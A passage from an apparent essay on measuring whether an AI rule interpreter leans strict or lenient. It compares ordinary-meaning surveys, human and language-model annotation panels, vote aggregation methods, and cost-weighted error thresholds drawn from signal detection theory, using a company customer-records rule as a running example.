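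Tobia suggests that each method may suit a different kind of rule. A ban on "any and all vehicles" points to the wide sense of "vehicle", while a ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" points to the narrow one. This is sensible, but the choice of method then depends on a first reading of the rule.

### The reply from Lee and Mouritsen

Lee and Mouritsen object that Tobia assumes his unaided group's answers reflect the true ordinary meaning. In their view, surveys are not inherently better than other methods at revealing what speakers know about their language, and a bare question about whether an airplane is a vehicle leaves out the sentence and situation that shape meaning in a real rule. They also argue that the narrow results came from how Tobia presented the usage data, and that corpus methods in general don't have this bias. They deny that they always favor a word's most frequent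 sense. A researcher can use a corpus to examine several senses, and can build one from the speech of whichever community matters, such as legislators when studying intent or the general public when studying fair notice.

A survey about a single word can miss how context changes its meaning. *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez 2025) describes an experiment by the legal scholars Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, in which people read a rule about "gin, bourbon, vodka, tequila, rum, and other beverages" as leaving out orange juice. A survey asking only whether orange juice is a beverage would have given the wrong answer for that rule. But this is a reason to put the whole rule in the survey, and it is an equally strong objection to using a list of words that appear near "vehicle" in the news.

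The objection about the unaided group is harder to resolve, because any test of a measure needs something to compare it with. Tobia asks supporters of corpus methods to show by experiment that their method tracks ordinary meaning. They can hardly do that without independent evidence of what ordinary people understand, and asking those people seems the obvious way to get it. If the case for this baseline is that people can know in advance what a rule requires of them, their own understanding of the rule is what matters. A survey can measure that understanding badly, but it does so more directly than a corpus.

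### How far readers agree in real disputes

Martínez's main study, published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, tested 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 laypeople on whole rules. The rules came from 180 real disputes in which a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text. Most of these disputes depended on a choice between two competing canons, the maxims for reading legal texts. Each participant read eight short items and said how the rule applied. In one item, based on a Virginia case about a law against letting any "horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" run at large, participants had to say whether the law also covered a turkey. The relevant canon holds that listing some things implies excluding others.

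On average, 74.7% of laypeople and 77.3% of lawyers chose the more popular reading of an item. The courts' reading matched that of most laypeople in 139 of the 180 cases (77.2%) and that of most lawyers in 143 (79.4%). Martínez takes this as evidence that judges who claim to follow plain meaning are usually trying to, and that canons are not just a way to justify the result a judge prefers.

The agreement is real but weaker than 75% suggests, because the more popular of two answers always gets at least half the votes. A 75% majority is midway between an even split and unanimity. Martínez also sampled only cases in which a judge had called the meaning plain, and chose disputes that a general audience could follow. Readers may well agree less about texts that judges call ambiguous.

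The courts' answers also matched people's answers much less often with some canons than with others. *Ejusdem generis* limits a general phrase at the end of a list to things like those in the list. When courts relied on it, only 38.7% of lay answers and 44.8% of lawyers' answers matched the court's. People seemed to follow this same canon in the gin and orange juice example, so an interpreter can't assume that a canon that matches ordinary meaning in one case will match it in every case.

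The participants' confidence is a problem for the argument from fair notice. Laypeople were on average 86.5% sure of their own reading, and those in the minority also tended to be highly confident. About a quarter of readers can therefore read a rule differently from the majority without realizing there is anything to ask about. The new salesperson knows the ordinary meaning of her rule in advance only if she is in the majority.

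### Which ordinary reader

Some judges and scholars want the reading of an ordinary speaker, and others want that of a skilled or well-informed reader. Martínez found that most lawyers and most laypeople chose the same reading in 146 of his 180 cases, so the two groups give opposite baselines in the other 34. Lawyers may not be able to correct for this difference by trying to think like laypeople. When they estimated how many laypeople would share their reading, they correctly predicted whether it would be a majority in only 56% of trials, little better than chance.

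Tobia, Slocum and Nourse found that ordinary people often defer to legal experts about what legal terms mean, which further complicates measuring ordinary meaning. Someone who reads "consideration" in a contract may realize that it is a technical word and take it to mean whatever lawyers mean by it. Her understanding can then be stated in two ways, depending on what a survey asks. She may answer "careful thought" if asked what "consideration" means, but say that a lawyer would know if asked what it means in the contract.

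The second answer is the better guide to what the contract conveys to her, but it turns the ordinary-meaning baseline into an expert one for that word. The same could happen with company rules. If the IT department has a definition of "customer record", salespeople may accept that the rule uses it, even if none of them could recite it. This deference weakens the argument from fair notice, because these readers know in advance only that someone else knows what the rule requires, though it helps if they can look up the definition.

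### Language models as a measure

A survey for every disputed word would be slow and expensive, and language models look like a cheap substitute. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), which concerned a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline, the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". He reasoned that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from so much varied writing.

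In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with 138 scenarios about insurance contracts. In one, a policy covers damage to "car accessories", and the question is whether that includes a GPS navigation system. More than 1,300 US speakers of English had already judged the scenarios, with about 30 judgments on each. The researchers put every scenario to 15 models in nine wordings. Some wordings only reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", while others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the policy covered the loss.

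A reliable measure should give the same verdict however the question is worded, but only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a scenario did so across all nine wordings. Three of the models gave the same answer to the plain yes-or-no question in all 138 scenarios. GPT-4, the strongest performer, was much more consistent than most, with at least eight matching verdicts in about half of the scenarios. The test was severe, since one wording required the model to say whether it disagreed that the person was not covered, which would confuse many people. Still, even reordering the options changed the verdicts. Purushothama and colleagues warn that someone with a stake in the result could keep rewording the question until the model gave the answer they wanted.

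The models' agreement with people was moderate at best. GPT-4's answers to the plain question accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policy covered each loss. GPT-4 predicted the majority's verdict 83% of the time, using a threshold that the researchers set from the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time.

Martínez draws a more optimistic conclusion from similar numbers. He gave his 180 disputes to seven OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, and found that GPT-4 matched the lay majority in 140 of them, one more than the courts. The two studies disagree mostly about the standard a model has to meet. Purushothama and colleagues consider one error in six too many for a tool that helps decide lawsuits, whereas Martínez compares the models with judges, who err about as often. His comparison is more useful for choosing between a model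 and a judge, but a model's answer can still change when the question is rephrased, while a dictionary definition stays the same.

His results also suggest that it is better to ask a model what percentage of people would say yes than to ask it the same yes-or-no question many times. When he put a question to a model 100 times, it gave the same answer more than 95% of the time on average, even on settings meant to produce variety, so the repeated answers didn't show how much readers disagree, as a poll would. Asking for a percentage cut the error in the model's estimate of that disagreement by about half, and adding a few worked examples with real survey results reduced it further.

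Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, so their numbers are a poor guide to current models. A company that wants to use a newer model this way can repeat the test on its own rules. It would choose several wordings in advance, survey real readers about a sample of the disputed actions, and use the model for the rest only if its answers were stable and close to the survey. It should also avoid using the same model to check the agent's actions and to supply the ordinary meaning, since the measured lean may then be near zero simply because the model is being compared with itself.

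### One baseline or several

"Ordinary meaning" can refer to several baselines, so a tester has to choose whose reading counts, how much of the rule and its context those readers see, and how many of them must agree. Changing only the level of agreement required can reverse the direction in which the interpreter appears to lean.

The interpreter permitted 60 of the 100 disputed actions from the company's sales database. Suppose the company surveys its staff about every action and finds that at least 75% of staff would forbid 20 of them, a smaller majority would forbid another 10, a small majority would permit 20, and more than 75% would permit the remaining 50.

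| How the company turns the survey into verdicts | Actions that the baseline permits | Lean of an interpreter that permits 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid only what at least 75% of readers would forbid | 80 | −20 (strict) |
| Follow the majority | 70 | −10 (strict) |
| Permit only what at least 75% of readers would permit | 50 | +10 (lenient) |

If the baseline is meant to let people know what a rule requires, as the argument from fair notice holds, the readers should be the people the rule binds, and they should see the whole rule in context. When breaking the rule leads to punishment, the first row is the natural choice, because it forbids only what a large majority would recognize as forbidden. Fair notice is a weaker reason for that choice when the rule restrains an AI agent that can't be caught unawares in the same way, and whose mistakes affect customers who never read the rule.

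All three rows give the same verdict on 70 of the actions. On the other 30, readers disagree too much for their understanding alone to settle the verdict, so it depends on which row the company chooses. An honest tester would report the interpreter's lean on the 70 separately and say which row supplied the verdicts for the 30.

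## Measuring against a panel of human annotators

Under this baseline, the correct verdict is the one a group of people reaches when judging whether the act breaks the rule. The company could show five people the rule and all 100 disputed actions from its sales database, and treat their combined labels as correct. This resembles the staff survey about ordinary meaning, except that the panel's verdict is itself the standard. The survey answers are only evidence of what the words convey, so a tester could reject them as a bad measurement.

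### Why a panel's verdict might be the correct one

The best argument for a panel is that it can judge the actual case. The drafters may never have thought about merging two customer entries, and a dictionary can only define "change". Five people who see the merge can each judge whether it breaks the rule, based on the rule's wording, its apparent purpose and the circumstances. Someone has to take responsibility for deciding borderline cases, and a panel leaves a record of who decided them.

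Other people can also check a panel. The company can seat five new people and see whether they reach the same verdicts, or look up how each member voted and ask why. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people label whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither, includes such a check. Three of its 21 annotators were also authors of the paper, so they may have had a stake in the results. The researchers never let authors form a majority on any item. They also recalculated their measures of disagreement without the authors' labels, which is easier than removing a self-interested drafter's influence from a rule.

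A panel also lets a company measure neutrality by how often the interpreter agrees with the panel and which way it leans when it disagrees.

But a second panel won't always confirm the first. The same study compared older labels, each from a single person, with the majority label from five new annotators. The new majority kept 83% of the "contradicts" labels, 69% of the "supports" labels and 71% of the "neither" labels. Part of the change may come from using five people instead of one. Labels rarely flipped between "supports" and "contradicts", and many of the changes were to or from "neither". A panel that can only answer "permitted" or "forbidden" has to put its doubtful cases on one side or the other.

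### What the annotators are asked and shown

The form of the question put to annotators can change their verdicts. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes, covering clothes for an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in meals. Some participants read the code and said whether an item broke it. Others never saw the code and said only whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant reported at least one. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged every item under each method.

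People found fewer violations when asked about the code than when asked only about features, even though the codes prohibited exactly those features. The average gap in the share of people finding a violation was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. An interpreter that permitted meals at the same rate as the people who read the meal code would therefore look lenient by at least 15 points when measured against the people asked only about features.

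To check whether the people asked about features simply lacked context, the researchers told another group what the features were for, such as judging whether meals were healthy. For meals and dogs, this made no significant difference to the average answers. In all four settings, this group's answers still differed from those of the people who judged violations directly. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that judging a violation is a holistic act that doesn't divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule to them.

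Fuller's truck memorial suggests one reason, that people may consider a rule's purpose only when they judge whether someone broke it. A tester should normally ask the panel whether the act breaks the rule, because that is the question the interpreter has to answer. That question also lets annotators excuse acts they consider harmless, so a company that wants its wording applied strictly has to tell them.

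The annotators also need the relevant facts. A panel that sees only a log of edits to the company's database will probably judge that an edit was forbidden, even if it followed the manager's message "looks fine, tidy it up". A panel that also sees the message may split over whether it counts as approval. If the interpreter saw the message and the panel didn't, the measured lean partly reflects that difference in information.

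### Who sits on the panel

*Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) uses simulations to study how a moderation team's demographic mix affects what it removes. The simulations drew on about 500,000 ratings in which 16,221 Americans judged 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. For each comment they rated, people had said how toxic it was and whether to allow it, remove it or decide based on context. In each run, Chen and Lee drew a team of 20 of these raters to match a chosen demographic mix. They assigned each comment the team had rated to a randomly chosen member who had rated it, and that person's recorded answer decided whether the comment stayed. They then calculated how much of the toxicity perceived by each group had been removed, and repeated the process 2,000 times for each mix.

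As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in the toxicity that women perceived fell from 22.5% to 12%. The results also changed with more realistic teams:

| Team matched to | Reduction in toxicity perceived by women | Reduction in toxicity perceived by men |
|---|---|---|
| US general population | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Reddit's mostly male moderators | 12.1% | 15.0% |

A representative team didn't treat every group equally. Under all four realistic mixes that Chen and Lee tried, Black respondents had the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents did better than others only when they made up more than about 40% of the team. The pattern persisted when several members voted on each comment, and the threshold rose to roughly 70% when the decision went to a majority of five. The simulations with several voters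 used a statistical model to estimate how people would have voted on comments they hadn't rated.

These effects may hardly show up in a measure of lean. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers estimated that women wanted to remove 33% of comments and men 30%. At those rates, a team that went from 10% to 90% men would remove only two or three fewer comments per hundred. Most of the change in women's protection would then have to come from which comments the team removed, so two panels can be almost equally strict overall and protect different people.

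The study has limits as evidence about rules. Its respondents applied their own standards rather than a written rule, and it measured perceived toxicity, not how many verdicts changed. Its sample also overrepresents contested comments. Each comment had only about five ratings, so the person who decided whether to remove it may also have supplied part of her own group's toxicity score, which would exaggerate the match between a team and its group. A written rule should reduce differences between annotators, but they can persist where its wording leaves room for interpretation.

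How much a panel's makeup matters depends on the category. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people labeled social media posts about US elections, and their ideology was strongly related to how often they applied the label "speculation" but only weakly related to how often they applied "conspiracy". Choosing the panel would therefore require more care for a rule against speculation than for a rule against conspiracy theories.

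*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that has developers choose the makeup of the panel explicitly. A developer allocates seats to annotators with particular characteristics. The system predicts how individual annotators would vote on a new case, samples many juries with that mix and combines their verdicts. The developer can then see whether a different mix would change the result, but the system can't determine which mix is right. For the customer-records rule, the company could seat salespeople, the staff who maintain the database, or customers. Salespeople know the work best, but they have a stake in the outcome because they gain from quick edits.

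A company should at least record whom it chose for its panel. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of datasets for detecting hate speech, found that more than half of them (78) did not report their annotators' demographics, so nobody can later audit the membership of those panels.

### Combining the votes

The survey also found that 48 of the datasets settled disagreements by simple majority, while 27 brought in additional annotators. The choice of method can affect the measured lean more than the interpreter's own decisions do. Suppose the company's five annotators split three to two in favor of forbidding in each of 100 cases. Under a simple majority, the panel forbids all 100. If the tester keeps the vote shares instead, each case counts as two-fifths permitted, for a total of 40 permissions. An interpreter that permits 40 of the cases is lenient by 40 against the majority, but has no lean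 against the vote shares. If the company required four votes to forbid an act, the panel would permit all 100, and the same interpreter would be strict by 60.

Removing the lean here adds errors, as it does when evidence of the drafters' intent is thin, because every case has the same split and there is no basis in the votes for choosing which 40 cases to permit. The interpreter that permits 40 contradicts 240 of the 500 votes, while one that forbids everything contradicts only 200.

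The majority's verdicts can also change from one panel to the next. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) separates majorities above two-thirds from those between a half and two-thirds. A three-to-two vote falls in the weaker class. Suppose that 60% of the people who might sit on the panel would forbid each of the 100 actions, and the company draws five of them at random for each action. A majority of the five would vote to forbid only about 68% of the time. A second round of panels would therefore permit about 32 of the 100 actions, and the interpreter's lean would drop from +40 to about +8 even though nobody had changed their mind. With 25 people per action, a majority would forbid about 85% of the time. The vote shares would add up to about 40 permissions in every round.

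The company must also decide whether annotators vote on the whole verdict or on each condition of the rule. The two methods can give inconsistent results, as they did with the three drafters and the archive folder.

### Whether disagreement is error

The right way to combine votes depends partly on why annotators disagree. One view is that each case has a true label and that annotators sometimes get it wrong. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene built a model on this view, in which nobody observes the true labels and each annotator has characteristic rates of error. The calculation starts with a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority's verdicts. It uses that guess to estimate how often each annotator errs, then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to annotators who seem to err less. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

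A simplified version shows how the weighting works. Suppose an act is equally likely to be permitted or forbidden before anyone votes, annotators err independently, and annotator $i$ is right with probability $a_i$ whichever label is true. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{permitted} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{votes})} = \frac{\prod_{i \text{ voting to permit}} \frac{a_i}{1-a_i}}{\prod_{j \text{ voting to forbid}} \frac{a_j}{1-a_j}}$$

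If the two annotators who vote to permit are each right 90% of the time, the top of the fraction is 9 × 9 = 81. If the three who vote to forbid are each right 60% of the time, the bottom is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375. The odds that the act is permitted are then 24 to 1, or a 96% chance, even though the majority voted to forbid it.

This is a sensible correction if the three were tired or hadn't read the manager's message. But the model estimates accuracy only from patterns of agreement among the annotators' labels. An annotator who always reads "change" as excluding merges will appear to make many errors if the others disagree, even if the drafters shared her reading.

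*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) describes simulations in which the researchers set the true labels, then checked whether the annotators' combined labels reproduced the true difference between two groups in how often a label applied. When most annotators were right more often than not, majority voting exaggerated the difference in crowds of fewer than 15 but approached the true figure as the crowd grew. When annotators were mostly wrong, majority voting did not converge on the true figure, while Dawid and Skene's method did to some extent. Testers of a disputed rule can't run this check on their own panel because they have no true labels.

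The other view is that disagreement among annotators can show that a rule is unsettled. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that majority voting overwrites the experience of minorities, and that the usual agreement measures reward projects for removing annotators who differ. A company that drops "unreliable" annotators until the rest agree will have a more consistent baseline, but it may have removed the evidence that its rule has two reasonable readings.

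Panels can contain both careless people and people with a different view, and *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method for telling them apart. In one set of simulations, the researchers fixed the rate of spam at 10%, made 20% of the items divisive, and varied the size of the minority and the number of annotators per item. The method needed more annotators per item to recover the opinions of smaller minorities. If a minority makes up 10% of the pool, about 59% of randomly drawn panels of five will include none of its members.

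A company can distinguish some mistaken votes from real disagreements about the rule by talking to its annotators. If a dissenter changes her vote after seeing a message she had missed, her first vote was an error. If she has seen everything and can explain how she reads the rule, her vote is evidence that the rule is unsettled.

*Web(er) of Hate* distinguishes guidelines that prescribe a single interpretation from guidelines that ask for annotators' own judgments, and accepts a single final label only for the first kind. If the sales manager gives the panel a guide stating that merging counts as a change, a vote to permit an unapproved merge is a mistake under that guide. But the panel is then mostly repeating her reading, so the company is measuring drafters' intent indirectly.

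### Replacing the people with models

Human panels, like surveys, are slow and expensive, and language models can take their place. In a test by He and colleagues, five openly available models (two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama) judged real conversations against rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, seeing one rule at a time. To save computation, the researchers ran all 56 rules on 1,000 of the 5,000 conversations, then only the five most disputed rules on all 5,000.

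They measured disagreement with entropy, a quantity from information theory. If $p(y)$ is the share of judges who give verdict $y$, the disagreement about a conversation is

$$D = -\sum_{y} p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

With five judges and two possible verdicts, $D$ is 0 when all five agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two. $D$ is the same whether the three favor permitting or forbidding, so it can't measure lean. Researchers also use entropy for human labels, and *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) cautions that a high value can reflect legitimate differences of opinion.

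On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. That share was over 85% for the rule that a response must indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit, but only 21% for a rule about respecting freedom of thought, expression and religion. A single dissenter is enough for a conversation to count, so these figures can make the judges look more divided than they are. If each judge independently departed from a common verdict 13% of the time, about half of the conversations would have at least one dissenter.

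Some of the disagreement may be about whether a rule applies, rather than what it means. The most disputed rule required a response to clearly recognize a right to equality and fair treatment. Many requests to a chatbot, such as for help with a spreadsheet formula, have nothing to do with equality. A judge could pass a response to such a request because it violates nobody's rights, or fail it because it doesn't recognize any. He et al. note that Constitutional AI never explicitly checks whether a rule applies to the situation.

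A result in their appendix fits this explanation. When they gave one of the models 12 different instructions for reading the rules, the equality rule was the most stable of the 56, with an entropy of at most 0.03. How that model read the rule's words made almost no difference to its verdicts, so the five judges probably disagreed for another reason, such as different habits for handling rules that don't apply.

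### What "default leaning" measures

The finding that all five models leaned towards broad readings is based on a score called "default leaning". The score counts only conversations in which the "Broad" instruction (serve the rule's purpose) and the "Narrow" one (keep to its words) led to opposite verdicts. A score of +1 means a model's unguided verdict always matched Broad, and −1 means it always matched Narrow. Suppose the instructions lead to opposite verdicts in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and the unguided verdict matches Broad in 70 of those 100. The score is (70 − 30)/100, or +0.4.

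A score of zero means that the model sided with each instruction equally often. This doesn't show that the model is neutral, because zero is only the midpoint between two readings that the researchers chose. A different Narrow instruction would change which conversations qualify, and could change the score even if the model's unguided verdicts stayed the same. The score also leaves out the other 900 conversations, where the model may be too lenient or too strict by any of the baselines.

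Leaving the judge without instructions doesn't provide a neutral starting point either, as He and colleagues conclude from these leanings.

### Why agreement does not show correctness

Telling all five judges to read the rules the same way usually made them agree more. The researchers tried 12 instructions, Broad and Narrow plus ten based on legal canons, on the five most disputed rules. Average entropy fell in 55 of the 60 combinations of rule and instruction, although some of the drops were very small. The largest drop was on the equality rule, from 0.81 to 0.55, when the judges were told to treat anything missing from a list as deliberately left out. On a rule about preferring human control, the Broad instruction raised entropy from 0.64 to 0.66.

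Greater agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are better. Five judges given the Narrow instruction might all permit a response that the same five would all forbid given the Broad one. Entropy would be zero both times, but the verdicts can't both be correct. A human panel can likewise be unanimous because its members have all studied the same guide.

Rewording the rule is another way to produce agreement. He and colleagues had a model reword rules so that one judge would reach the same verdict under all 12 instructions. One version of the procedure, which kept whichever rewording produced the least disagreement, turned a rule about minimizing long-term risks for humanity into a requirement that every response include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. Judges should easily agree on whether a response contains a rhyme, but the new rule no longer serves the original purpose. Seven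 human reviewers gave the new wording an average score of −0.86, where −1 meant that the meaning had changed significantly. Another version also penalized large edits, and the reviewers judged that its rewordings mostly kept the original meaning. The researchers acknowledge that their method improves consistency but doesn't guarantee that a rule still matches what its author intended.

### What is lost when one answer replaces several

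Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, object to treating this kind of disagreement as noise. They use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model choosing one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the people who would otherwise argue about it. One of their examples is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to check its library for books that a law had prohibited for depicting "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, but someone who reads only a yes or no answer can't tell that it is.

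People who read such an answer don't see the other reasonable readings, and may mistake a choice between values for a neutral finding. The power to settle the term's meaning moves from accountable people, such as judges and school boards, to the companies that build the models. The choice can also become entrenched if researchers reuse the model's labels as "ground truth". A majority vote among human annotators carries some of these risks too, but a company can keep the minority's votes and ask those annotators for their reasons.

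Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply this argument to the panel of five models. They argue that the disagreement over humanity's benefit shows that the rule requires the judge to make a moral choice on which reasonable people differ. They add that the problem would remain, and might be worse, if all five models had agreed, because it would then seem that only one reading was correct.

They are right that agreement among models can hide a contested choice, particularly when the models have similar training. Their inference from disagreement is weaker, because models can also disagree when they are confused or when the rule has nothing to do with the conversation, as may have happened with the equality rule. To find out whether a rule has several reasonable readings, someone has to check whether people can defend each verdict in the disputed cases.

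They also accept that a model often has to settle on one reading to be useful. The company's agent must either merge the two customer entries or leave them alone, but a baseline can record a three-to-two split. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the case to human policymakers if the verdicts differ. A company could similarly use a panel of models to find disputed actions for its human annotators to judge. If it publishes the annotators' votes alongside the combined verdicts, anyone who prefers a different way of combining the votes can recalculate the interpreter's lean.

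## Balancing false permissions and false prohibitions

When a panel splits three to two over whether to merge two customer entries, the company learns that the case is doubtful, but its agent still has to merge the entries or leave them alone. Under the last of the four baselines, a balance of costs, the interpreter settles such cases by choosing the verdict it expects to do less harm.

### Who pays for a mistake

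Any interpreter will sometimes misread an unclear rule, and someone is harmed when it does. If the agent merges two entries that belong to different people, a customer may get a stranger's order. If it refuses a merge that the rule permits, a salesperson loses ten minutes asking for approval. An interpreter that always follows the more likely reading treats these two mistakes as equally bad. It exposes customers to large losses to spare the staff small ones, even though it looks even-handed. On this argument, a fair interpreter considers the size of each loss, and either keeps the total as low as it can or spreads it evenly over the people affected.

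The seriousness of each possible mistake can also decide a case when other evidence doesn't. If half the staff surveyed would forbid an edit and half would permit it, the wording alone doesn't favor either verdict, but wrongly forbidding the edit and wrongly permitting it are probably not equally bad.

### The threshold for permitting an act

Let $p$ be the probability, given everything the interpreter knows, that the baseline forbids the act. Permitting the act is a mistake with probability $p$, and forbidding it is a mistake with probability $1-p$. Permitting therefore has the lower expected cost when

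$$p \times \text{cost of a false permission} < (1-p) \times \text{cost of a false prohibition}$$

which rearranges to

$$p < \frac{\text{cost of a false prohibition}}{\text{cost of a false permission} + \text{cost of a false prohibition}}$$

The loss from a mistake is how much worse the wrong verdict is than the right one in the same case. If the two mistakes have equal losses, the threshold is 0.5 and the interpreter follows the more likely reading. If the loss is 9 for a false permission and 1 for a false prohibition, the threshold falls to 0.1, so the agent should merge the entries only if it is more than 90% sure that the rule permits it.

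An interpreter that uses this threshold will often lean on purpose. Suppose it faces 100 disputed edits, each with a 20% chance that the baseline forbids it. Permitting them all would produce about 20 false permissions, for a loss of 180. Forbidding them all would produce about 80 false prohibitions, for a loss of 80. Forbidding them all therefore has the lower loss, even though it produces four times as many errors and a lean of −80.

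The formula assumes that the agent can only permit or forbid. Suppose it can also ask a manager who always knows the answer, and asking carries a loss of 0.5. The agent should then permit when $9p$ is below 0.5 (when $p$ is under about 0.06), forbid when $p$ is above 0.5, and ask in between. Asking stops being worthwhile once its loss exceeds 0.9, the highest expected loss the agent faces by deciding alone.

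### Four interpreters that could each be called balanced

People can mean several things by "balancing" an interpreter's errors. Suppose four interpreters each judge the same 1,000 actions, of which the baseline forbids 200 and permits 800. A false permission again has a weight of 9 and a false prohibition a weight of 1.

| Interpreter | False permissions | False prohibitions | Share of forbidden actions it permits | Share of permitted actions it forbids | Total cost |
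|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | 10% | 10% | 180 + 80 = 260 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20% | 5% | 360 + 40 = 400 |
| C | 15 | 135 | 7.5% | 16.9% | 135 + 135 = 270 |
| D | 18 | 90 | 9% | 11.3% | 162 + 90 = 252 |

A is as likely to misjudge a forbidden action as a permitted one. B makes as many false permissions as false prohibitions, so it is the only one of the four that doesn't lean toward permitting or prohibiting. However, its errors do the most total damage. C's false permissions do as much total damage as its false prohibitions. D's errors do the least total damage.

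If false permissions hurt customers and false prohibitions hurt staff, C divides the burden equally between them. D's total burden is 18 lower than C's, but D shifts some of the burden from staff to customers, whose share rises from 135 to 162. A company that cares only about the total should choose D, while one that thinks neither group should carry more than the other has a reason to choose C.

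The ranking also depends on the weights. B has the lowest weighted error of the four if a false permission counts less than twice as much as a false prohibition. A has the lowest when the ratio is between 2 and 5, D when it is between 5 and 15, and C when it is higher. Two testers can therefore agree about all 1,000 actions and still recommend different interpreters because they disagree about how bad a misdirected order is.

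### Errors need a reading to be errors against

These figures assume that someone has already sorted the actions into 200 forbidden and 800 permitted. Suppose a panel chose those labels, and the company then learns that the drafters would have permitted 60 of the actions that the panel forbade. A had also forbidden all 60. If the company relabels them as permitted, A's 20 false permissions are now out of 140 forbidden actions, a rate of 14.3%. Its false prohibitions rise from 80 to 140, out of 860 permitted actions, a rate of 16.3%. A's verdicts are the same as before, but its error rates are no longer equal, its total cost rises from 260 to 320, and its lean doubles from −60 to −120.

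The probability $p$ has the same problem. A survey might suggest a 30% chance that most staff would forbid a particular merge, while the drafters' notes suggest only a 5% chance that they meant to forbid it. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent should refuse the merge if it uses the first figure and carry it out if it uses the second.

One could try to avoid this by counting only real consequences, such as lost orders and wasted time, and ignoring whether a verdict was "false" under the rule. That needs no other baseline, but it is no longer interpretation, because the agent would reach the same verdicts if someone deleted the rule. An agent like this would make any unapproved edit it expected to be harmless, even though the rule requires approval and the company may have written it because it didn't trust the agent to judge harm. Balancing the two kinds of error makes more sense as a way to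 act when unsure what another baseline requires than as a baseline of its own.

### An unbiased criterion and an optimal one

Psychologists use signal detection theory, a framework for studying how people classify noisy evidence, to distinguish an unbiased observer from one who makes the best decisions. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the example of a doctor deciding from an unclear scan whether a patient has cancer. Missing a cancer can be fatal, while a false alarm is merely stressful and expensive, so the doctor might reasonably lean towards a positive diagnosis.

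In the standard model, each case gives the observer a single noisy measurement. The measurements follow one bell curve when the thing to detect is present and another when it is absent. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, $d'$. The observer also sets a criterion, $c$, and reports a detection whenever the measurement is above it. Both can be calculated from the observer's answers:

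$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

$H$ is the share of real cases that the observer detects, and $F$ is the share of other cases in which the observer raises a false alarm. $z(q)$ is the value below which a share $q$ of a standard normal distribution falls.

For a rule interpreter, a detection is a verdict that the act breaks the rule, and a false alarm is a false prohibition. Interpreter A forbids 90% of forbidden actions and 10% of permitted ones, so its $d'$ is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and its criterion $c$ is 0. A criterion of 0 lies halfway between the two curves, and Locke and Robinson call it neutral.

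The optimal criterion usually lies elsewhere, because it depends on how common each kind of case is and on what each mistake costs. For the interpreter, their formula becomes

$$c_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{permitted actions}}{\text{forbidden actions}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false prohibition}}{\text{cost of a false permission}}\right)$$

With 800 permitted actions, 200 forbidden ones and false permissions weighted nine times as heavily as false prohibitions, this gives $\ln(4/9)/2.56$, or about −0.32. The negative sign means that A should forbid on weaker evidence than it does now. If the bell-curve model holds, moving to this criterion would leave A with about 11 false permissions and 134 false prohibitions, cutting its weighted error total from 260 to about 233. That is also lower than the total for D, which distinguishes forbidden from permitted actions about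 as well as A but has a criterion of only −0.06.

This is the earlier threshold in another form. Since 20% of all actions are forbidden, an action's $p$ is 0.2 when A knows nothing else about it, which is above the threshold of 0.1. A should therefore forbid by default, and permit only when its evidence is more than 2.25 times as likely for a permitted action as for a forbidden one.

An experiment that Locke and Robinson reanalyze shows how much the reference point matters. Participants heard tones, judged whether each was high or low, and earned four times as much for correctly identifying a high tone as for a low one. The criterion that would have earned the most was about −0.4, which favors answering "high". Healthy participants averaged −0.13, and participants with anxiety or low mood averaged 0.05. The second group was almost exactly neutral, but researchers describe it as more biased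 because they measure bias from the optimal criterion.

People can also move their criterion without getting better at the task. In *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias* (2020), the average criterion was −0.13 when the researchers stressed detecting targets and 0.73 when they told the same people to avoid false alarms, while sensitivity stayed similar. If language models respond the same way, telling one to be more careful about false permissions will make it stricter but won't help it understand the rule. Better evidence reduces the need for such a shift, because the optimal criterion moves closer to zero as $d'$ grows.

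### Legal doctrines that decide who bears the doubt

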